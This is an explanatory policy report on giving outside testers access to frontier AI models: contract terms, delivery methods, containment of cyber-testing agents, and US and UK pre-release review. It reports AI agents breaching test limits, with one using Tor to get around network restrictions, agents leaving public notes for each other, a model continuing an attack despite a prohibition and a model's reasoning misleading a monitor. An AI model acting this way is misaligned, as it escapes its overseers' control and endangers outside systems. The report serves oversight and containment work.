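Theft of a model's weights would be more serious than someone using another person's access, because the developer couldn't cut off the thief or monitor what they did. None of the July incidents involved stolen weights, and the reports on Mythos Preview describe people using the model online, not copying it. Anthropic still treats theft as an ongoing risk and thinks Mythos is capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Turning off the classifiers for a tester doesn't add to this risk, because the weights stay the same, but making a helpful-only model creates more dangerous weights that could be stolen.

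## What terms and protections make this access safer?

Most protections have to be in place before a test begins, because nobody can undo an attack on an outside company or recall a leaked copy of a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list many of these protections in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers private testers of closed models but not government regulators.

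The RUSI report came out in May 2026, two months before the incidents at UK AISI and Irregular came to light. It concentrates on people who might steal, leak or misuse a model, and makes the developer responsible for every technical control. In those incidents, the danger came from the models, and the testers ran the environments that failed to contain them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for this kind of danger. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* followed on 12 November and expressly covers cyber tests with safeguards reduced or disabled.

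### Choosing the tester and agreeing the scope

A developer can screen a tester's staff and, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, assess the tester's own security before granting access. Irregular would probably have passed a check of its people and purpose, but the fault was in its test environment, so the assessment has to cover that too. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. If a test is supposed to be offline, the simplest check is to try to reach the internet from inside it.

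That check wouldn't have helped UK AISI, whose internet connection was open on purpose. AISI had even used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform, and published an account of that work on 7 July, less than three weeks before the incident.

The developer and tester then agree what the test is for, which systems the agent may attack, whether it may contact anyone outside, and who can stop it. The agent's instructions need to state the same limits, but UK AISI's prompt stated them only in part. Instructions alone aren't enough, since Mythos 5 sometimes continued its simulated attack despite an explicit prohibition. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

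The contract should also settle who is liable if something goes wrong. Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers or a "safe harbour" for testers who act in good faith, meaning that the developer promises not to pursue them for work that would otherwise break its rules. But the promise binds only the developer, so a company whose server the model broke into could still make a claim against the tester, the developer or both. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that questions about legal liability were still unanswered when Irregular's incidents became public.

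### Choosing the least permissive version

Hurel and colleagues apply the security principle of least privilege, under which testers ask only for the access their test requires. Which restrictions need to be removed depends on what is being tested. A tester who wants to know whether the model's classifiers hold up needs them switched on. Someone checking whether the model refuses on its own needs the classifiers off but the refusal training intact. Removing the model's refusals is justified only when testing the most it can do, and for a hacking test a cyber-permissive model may be enough.

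A tester can also begin with the launch version and switch to the less-restricted version only when the launch version refuses, as CAISI did with GPT-5.5. This limits use of the less-restricted version and leaves a record of when the tester needed it. This approach works less well in long automated tests, where a model may do weak work without openly refusing and nobody is there to notice.

The RUSI report rates the risks of each type of access in a matrix. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for an attack that would be much harder without it. Permission to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, gets a high rating for four risks: tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it as a weapon, and keeping access after it should have ended. Permission to send questions and read answers gets a high rating only for bypassing safeguards.

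The matrix is a poor guide to the risk of a helpful-only model because it has no separate category for a version without refusals. A tester who used such a model through an ordinary interface would fall into the question-and-answer category, where the rating for use as a weapon is only medium, even though the model would help with attacks that the public version refuses. Developers therefore need to assess how much of the model a tester can reach separately from how much harm it will help with.

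### Delivering the model

The delivery method determines who can see the model, the test questions and the results. The table shows the usual arrangement for four methods, though a contract can change some details.

| Delivery | Who can see the model's weights | Who can see the test questions | Who can see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted interface | Developer | Tester, and the developer unless it agrees not to look | Both |
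| Work at the developer's site | Developer, and the tester as far as the developer allows | Usually both | Both, and the developer can check what leaves |
| Classified facility | Whoever controls the computers holding the model | Cleared staff | Cleared staff, and the developer as far as the government allows |
| Privacy-preserving tools | Developer | Tester | Whoever the two sides have agreed on |

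With a developer-hosted interface, the tester sends prompts to the developer's servers, and the model's weights stay there. The developer can record what the tester does and cut off access immediately. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting the interface to the functions that the agreed test needs. Hosting protects the model well, but it does little to protect the outside world from an agent, because the commands run wherever the tester has put the agent's tools.

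The developer can also read the questions and could train a later model on them. A promise not to store or train on test data reduces this risk, but the tester may be unable to check that the developer has kept that promise.

On-site work suits tests that need the model's activations or weights. The tester can examine them on the developer's machines, in what the RUSI report calls a "no-export" environment, which prevents anyone from copying them out. This arrangement gives the tester the least privacy, since the developer owns the computers and can inspect whatever the tester takes home. It also requires travel and takes up the tester's time, which matters when a test lasts only two or three weeks.

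A classified facility protects the government's secrets, but if it has no connection to the developer's servers, someone has to bring in a copy of the model's weights. From then on, the developer can't monitor how the copy is used or withdraw it.

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights later ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A classified facility should be far more secure than a university laboratory, but a leak from it would be just as permanent. Secrecy can also slow repairs, because the developer may receive a warning without the details it needs to reproduce the problem.

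#### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

Privacy-preserving tools are designed to let a developer keep its model secret and a tester keep its questions secret during a test. One such tool is the secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the tester supplies the encrypted questions. Before either side releases its decryption key, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program in the enclave, and both sides check that it matches the program they agreed on. The program then runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a single score.

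An attacker can sometimes work out an enclave's secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Hurel and colleagues include such side-channel attacks among the risks of giving testers access to the computers that run a model. An enclave also suits a fixed list of questions better than a hacking test, in which an agent needs tools and a network to act on.

The tester's privacy also conflicts with the developer's monitoring. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review testers' sessions and look for suspicious patterns in their questions. A developer that can't read the questions can't do either, so the tester or an agreed program inside the enclave has to watch for misuse instead. For most cyber tests, the best compromise is probably a developer-hosted interface and a well-isolated test network. The other methods are worth using when a test needs access to the model's internals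 or has to keep its questions secret from the developer.

### Watching the test and ending access

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting agents to an allowlist, a list of the only outside addresses they may reach. At UK AISI, an agent used the Tor network to get around restrictions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An allowlist would have blocked Tor, but it might not have stopped the attack, because the agents needed to download tools and a tester could easily have allowed GitHub as a common source of them.

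The agencies also recommend routing any permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. A gateway could allow downloads from GitHub while blocking new accounts, messages and code submissions. It could also have interfered with the public notes that one agent left for others. The agencies advise using each machine only once and limiting communication between agents, but fresh machines alone wouldn't have removed notes on somebody else's website.

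A monitor must be fast enough to stop a run and hard for the model to mislead. UK AISI's alert came three days after the activity began, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The US practices therefore call for organisations to test their monitors and to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The Australian guidance also calls for operators to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

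A tester's credentials should expire automatically when the test ends. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials and forgotten accounts as risks for every kind of access. In August 2025, for example, thieves took login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data. A forgotten account could similarly let a thief use a less-restricted model without stealing the model itself.

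The rules for keeping records are harder to settle. Hurel and colleagues propose contract terms that require testers to destroy data, which reduces the damage if someone later breaks into the tester's systems. But NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to retain evidence. Old records can matter because incidents may be discovered late. Anthropic, for example, didn't discover one January incident until August. If the tester has deleted its copy, the developer may hold the only record of what its own model did. A contract could avoid this by requiring the tester to keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period or give one to an independent body.

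#### What the tester has to report, and when

A reporting clause needs a deadline. UK AISI discovered the July activity on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. Hurel and colleagues suggest a deadline measured in hours for telling the developer about newly discovered dangerous capabilities, and a similar deadline would make sense for incidents.

The clause also has to define an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breach the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. Including implicit limits matters because the prompts in Irregular's tests set no limits on where to look for the flag. If the definition had covered only explicit limits, a tester could have argued that no incident had occurred. The agencies also define near-misses, in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable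 but didn't happen. If a contract covers these too, developers can learn about a weakness before it causes harm.

### What has changed since July 2026

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and promised three changes. Staff would have to justify internet access for a test instead of allowing it by default. New monitoring could flag or block actions outside a test's scope while the test ran. The institute would also check that tasks were correctly specified and that an agent could solve them by the intended route. AISI said it already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber tests.

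On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that all three changes were in place and most testing could resume. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, which AISI described as a first phase. The changes closely match the known causes of the incident, but the account is AISI's own, and only an outside review could confirm that the new controls work.

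OpenAI promised in August to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review was to cover how it identifies high-risk tests, how it judges requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a test. These are the right subjects, since a developer that agrees to switch off its classifiers is well placed to ask first where the agent will run.

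| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK AISI: three changes to its cyber tests | In place since 1 October, with more work to follow |
| UK AISI: search of past tests for similar behaviour | Outcome unconfirmed |
| METR: independent review of the UK AISI incident | Planned in August; completion unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: review of its outside testing | Outcome unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: talks with other developers, institutes and testers | Outcome unconfirmed |
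| Irregular: white paper on containing agents in cyber tests | No sign of publication |

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that staff had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The quick correction is only partly reassuring, because the internet connection had been open in at least one test six months before anyone noticed. A white paper explaining why no check had caught the error would be more useful to other testers than this brief account.

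#### Is there a shared standard?

In May, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access. More guidance has appeared since then, but none of it is a binding industry standard. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from the international network of government AI institutes, advises outside testers on choosing and running tests and on drawing out a model's abilities. It dates from July, before the incidents became public. The US practices come closest to a common standard for containment, and the Australian guidance also recommends limiting permissions and preparing to shut a test down.

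UK AISI is also working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Voluntary guidance can change quickly as agents improve, which helps because settings that were safe one year proved unsafe the next. But a tester under pressure to finish before a launch can ignore it. Developers could make much of it binding without a new law by writing it into their contracts with testers.

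### Who pays, and can the tester be frank?

Irregular depends on business from the companies whose models it tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients and reports that investors valued the company at $450 million in September 2025. Payment by a developer doesn't make a result wrong, but it can put pressure on the tester. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but auditors work under laws and professional rules on independence that have few equivalents in AI testing. A developer could reduce the pressure by agreeing a fixed fee in advance, or several developers could pay into a fund that chooses the tester.

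Public funding frees UK AISI from commercial pressure, but the institute still depends on developers' goodwill. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes UK AISI's access to unreleased models as under threat. Governments can also interfere with this access. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models.

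The institute has nevertheless published findings that developers can't have welcomed. OpenAI included the institute in testing GPT-6.2 Astra even after its unfavourable report on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic brought it back after excluding it from the tests of Mythos 5.1. Nobody has shown that the exclusion was a punishment, and Anthropic had an obvious safety reason to pause outside cyber tests. These cases show that a tester can be frank and keep its access, but outsiders, who would see only the finished report, can't tell how often a tester has softened or omitted a finding.

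#### Who may publish

Few agreements between developers and testers are public, so it's hard to know what they forbid. A narrow confidentiality clause might protect only a model's design, for example, or the details of an unfixed flaw. A broader clause could stop a tester from publishing any result without permission, or even from confirming that it tested the model. The developer could then approve favourable results and hold back the rest, which would make the published results misleading as a group.

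The contract terms in the RUSI report protect the developer's intellectual property, require prompt disclosure to the developer, and give good-faith testers some legal protection. They don't include a right to publish. A contract could include that right and still protect security. For example, the developer might have two weeks to correct errors and identify dangerous details, after which the tester could publish its main conclusion even if the developer objected. The tester would also need permission to warn a government directly about a serious danger, in case the developer didn't act.

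SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that testers can publish their results without compromising security. SecureBio reported a failure in the model's refusal training to OpenAI, checked the correction, and published its findings 15 days after the model's release, when a description of the problem was of little use to attackers.

### Secrecy for security and secrecy for the company

Some secrecy clearly protects the public, such as withholding a working jailbreak, the details of an unpatched flaw or a set of test questions. This secrecy is usually needed only until a specific event, such as the release of a patch or the retirement of a test.

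Irregular's silence in August is harder to defend. On 7 August, Martin reported that the company had declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same problem. Irregular replied that its investigation was still under way and that there were "no current open issues". But *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had already told four developers about the problem in late July. The fourth, Google, disclosed its incident last, in September.

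A short delay could have been justified, because the owners of the affected systems needed time to secure them and Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality. Neither reason required Irregular to conceal how many clients were affected. Disclosing the number would not have helped an attacker, and other testers and developers would have learned that a single supplier's mistake had spread across the industry. Instead, the public learned of the incidents one company at a time, although Irregular itself regarded them as the same fault.

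Security researchers already handle this conflict by reporting a flaw privately, giving the owner a fixed time to repair it, and then publishing. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar coordinated disclosure for AI testing. If all developers whose models have the same flaw faced one deadline, no company could delay publication about the others, and a developer that wanted more time would have to give a security reason.

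## Who decides which agencies see a model first, and is it still voluntary?

No US law requires developers to show the government a new model before releasing it. But since June 2026 the federal government has set up its own early review, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. In September it also asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Critics on the left and right argue that a company can no longer safely refuse.

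### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is largely about defending government and private computer systems. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

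The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, and a model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. The Commerce Department, whose testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with five developers, is consulted only on the wider design, not on this decision.

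Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to security companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice. But the order sets only a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply.

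| Decision | Who makes it under the order |
|---|---|
| Whether to take part | The developer |
| Which models are covered | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| Which agencies get the model | Not specified; the text refers only to "the Federal Government" |
| Which partners get it early | The developer and the government together |
| When the public gets it | The developer; no agency gains a power to delay release |
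| Whether to reduce safeguards for the review | Not specified |

The order requires only "access", which could mean the launch version, a version with its classifiers off, or a copy of the weights. The difference matters because the benchmark measures hacking ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold if the NSA tested a version that refused hacking tasks. CAISI often receives less-restricted versions, but under its own agreements.

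*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) also notes that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the work, such as helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

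Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, so it doesn't stop an agency from using powers it already has under other laws. The Commerce Department used such powers ten days later.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say what the framework contains, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

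After White House officials met large technology companies on 4 August, the news article *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. This could spare small developers a review they can't afford, but a model's price doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so an exempt model could soon match one that the government had reviewed, and its developer could not recall it once released.

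According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the larger companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The larger companies can therefore plan launches around the rules, but a newcomer may not know whether the rules cover its model. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

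It still had not done so by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still wouldn't release information about the framework.

### The June export controls

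On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries, and they can also cover giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because a public service can't easily check every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

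Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently prompted the decision, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If so, the government had a plausible security concern, because a good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would give the public the hacking skills that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. But a ban based on nationality is poorly suited to that danger, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Transformer also objects that the government based its decision on no formal test or agreed threshold, and that acting after launch disrupted customers everywhere.

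The legal basis is also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review examines the theory that letting a foreigner use a model exports whatever the model might produce. Because those outputs don't exist yet, the user has only "potential access" to them, which the Commerce Department's export bureau has said doesn't count as a release of technology. The department could instead have tried to list the models as controlled items, but the relevant category depended on a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

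### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. In a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

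Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the list of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. Sharing a list with officials may not mean asking for their approval, though they could still object to a name.

Both cases came before the August framework, so they don't show how it works. However, GPT-5.6 did follow the sequence in the June order, going first to the government, then to selected partners, and then to the public.

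### Does this amount to licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's approval before it releases a product, and faces a penalty for releasing it without approval. The June order includes neither the requirement nor the penalty. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the government's actions together have the same effect as licensing, because the administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when it comes out. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June, so the criticism isn't simply partisan. Its author had predicted that the order would create involuntary preapproval and saw the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases as confirmation.

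The Center for American Progress worries most about abuse, such as a president secretly giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company's model while letting a favoured competitor launch. The centre gives no evidence that either has happened, but says the public might not find out if it did. It also notes that the administration has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk", which makes it harder to judge why the government acted against Fable 5. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

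The critics haven't shown that the government punished Anthropic for refusing to cooperate. A jailbreak apparently triggered the government's action, and the order was only ten days old. Other companies could still conclude that consulting officials before a launch is safer.

A rough calculation shows how strong that pressure could be. Suppose cooperating delays a launch by *d* days, while going ahead alone carries a probability *q* that the government will force the model off the market for *w* days. If a day of withdrawal harms the company *k* times as much as a day of delay, cooperating is less harmful on average when *q* > *d*/(*kw*). The delay for GPT-5.6 was about 12 days, and Anthropic's models were off the market for 19. If a day of withdrawal is as harmful as a day of delay, cooperating is the better choice only when the risk of withdrawal is above 63%. If withdrawal is three times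 as harmful per day, because customers already depend on the model, a 21% risk is enough. These figures come from one case of each kind, but they show how a company might feel compelled to cooperate without any legal duty.

The administration's defence rests on the order's text, which rejects both licensing and "overly burdensome regulation." Officials can also point out that OpenAI received a request and waited only briefly. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms are much looser than licensing, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*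 reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The companies have mostly cooperated in public. Altman's disappointment is the clearest sign that OpenAI would have chosen differently, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to ease its later restrictions. Both companies need officials' goodwill for their next launches and can't criticise them freely, so their public statements are weak evidence of how voluntary the arrangement feels to them.

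An essay in Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would quickly fail in court without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. The need for legal authority protects companies less from informal requests than from formal requirements, because a court can't rule on a request that every company accepts.

### The dispute over UK access

Anthropic decided not to give UK AISI the Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. About two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

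The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "Because they’re American companies".

The policy resembles the sequence in the June order, if UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners". On that reading, Britain would get a model later rather than lose access. A delay can still defeat the purpose of testing before release. If a developer has a testable model 40 days before launch and US agencies use the first 30 days, British testers have ten days to find a problem and persuade the developer to fix it.

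It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the decision, while Stan says Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to a request. Anthropic had also paused outside cyber tests after the July incidents, and its announcement limited the model to US organisations. Any or all of these could explain the decision.

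On 12 October, the UK government announced that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited close work with the US. The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for the change. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

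The promise seems to have held so far, since the institute helped test both companies' November models, but it is unclear whether US agencies still get access first.

### Proposals for a legal duty

The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The September dispute is the best argument for giving it that power, because a request from another government put the institute's work at risk. A British law could, for example, forbid a developer from selling a model in the UK until the institute had tested it.

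Such a law would do little about the problem that prompted it. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and the British government demanded access, the company would probably obey the US government and launch the model later in Britain. The institute would still miss the chance to test it before its first release. Companies might also stop volunteering more than the law required.

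Ministers have not proposed such a duty. On 12 October, AISI published its statement that it did not seek to impose requirements on AI companies. Narayan was due to warn the same day that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, Narayan's planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI. The amendments would not oblige developers to hand over models.

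The government's position was much the same on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before a parliamentary committee. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office paper *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. An international rule would avoid some of the problems of a British one, but only if the US accepted it.

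The institute warned Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). That warning makes dependable access more important and is hard to reconcile with leaving access to the goodwill of companies and a foreign government.

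In a letter to the US Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of AI models. The Congressional Research Service cites a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president temporarily restrict a model. The government would have to disclose any use of this power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it.

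An audit requirement gives testers access to a model, and a power to restrict the model lets the government act on what they find, but neither guarantees a useful test of the model's abilities. If a law required only an "evaluation", a developer could comply by offering the public version, and testers couldn't tell whether the model was refusing a task or was unable to do it. To ensure a useful test, the law would also have to specify which safeguards to remove, where the test could run and how long the testers had.

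### Agencies with offensive missions

The NSA defends American national security systems, but it also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign ones. Its director has traditionally also led US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Early review could therefore give a powerful hacking tool to an agency that sometimes benefits when a flaw stays unfixed. Suppose NSA staff testing a new model discover a flaw in a popular phone. They could tell the manufacturer, which would make the phone safer for everyone who uses it, or keep the flaw secret so the agency can use it to spy on a foreign government. While it stays secret, criminals who find the same flaw can use it too.

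Published documents give some support to this objection. The Congressional Research Service interprets the June order as directing agencies to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. The order's text refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities", though any test of hacking ability produces information useful for attack. The Service also describes NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum signed three days later, which directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum is better evidence that the government wants to use such models in its operations, but it is separate from the early review.

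There is no public evidence that a US agency has used an unreleased model in an attack, but this is only mildly reassuring because such an operation would be secret.

If an agency keeps a software flaw secret, criminals may still get hold of it. In 2017, an unknown group published EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly developed and kept secret for years. Within weeks, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. Models could help an agency collect exploits like this much faster. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

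The order does make access to a covered model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, disclosure and use. A requirement on use could limit an agency to testing, which would answer much of the objection. But the detailed terms would be in the unpublished framework, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and operated within the law, but this doesn't rule out lawful offensive operations.

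The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. It could pass details of flaws found during a review straight to the people who can fix them, but the order doesn't require agencies to report those flaws to the clearinghouse. The order also doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a policy the White House published in 2017, under which agencies weigh whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret.

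Supporters of early review can reply that keeping the NSA out would achieve little. Security agencies can buy access to models through ordinary contracts, so early review may give them a model only a few weeks sooner. The NSA also knows how real attackers work, which makes it a good judge of which abilities are dangerous. The argument about contracts is weaker if the review version has fewer safeguards than the one the agency could buy.

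A developer could reduce the risk by hosting the model itself and recording how the agency uses it, but it would lose that check if the agency ran a copy in a classified facility. Insisting on strict terms may also hurt the developer. The Center for American Progress links the government's treatment of Anthropic to the company's attempt to negotiate its contract for AI services on classified systems. The government could separate the two roles itself by having CAISI run the tests, with NSA specialists advising, and by requiring testers to report every flaw they find to the clearinghouse.
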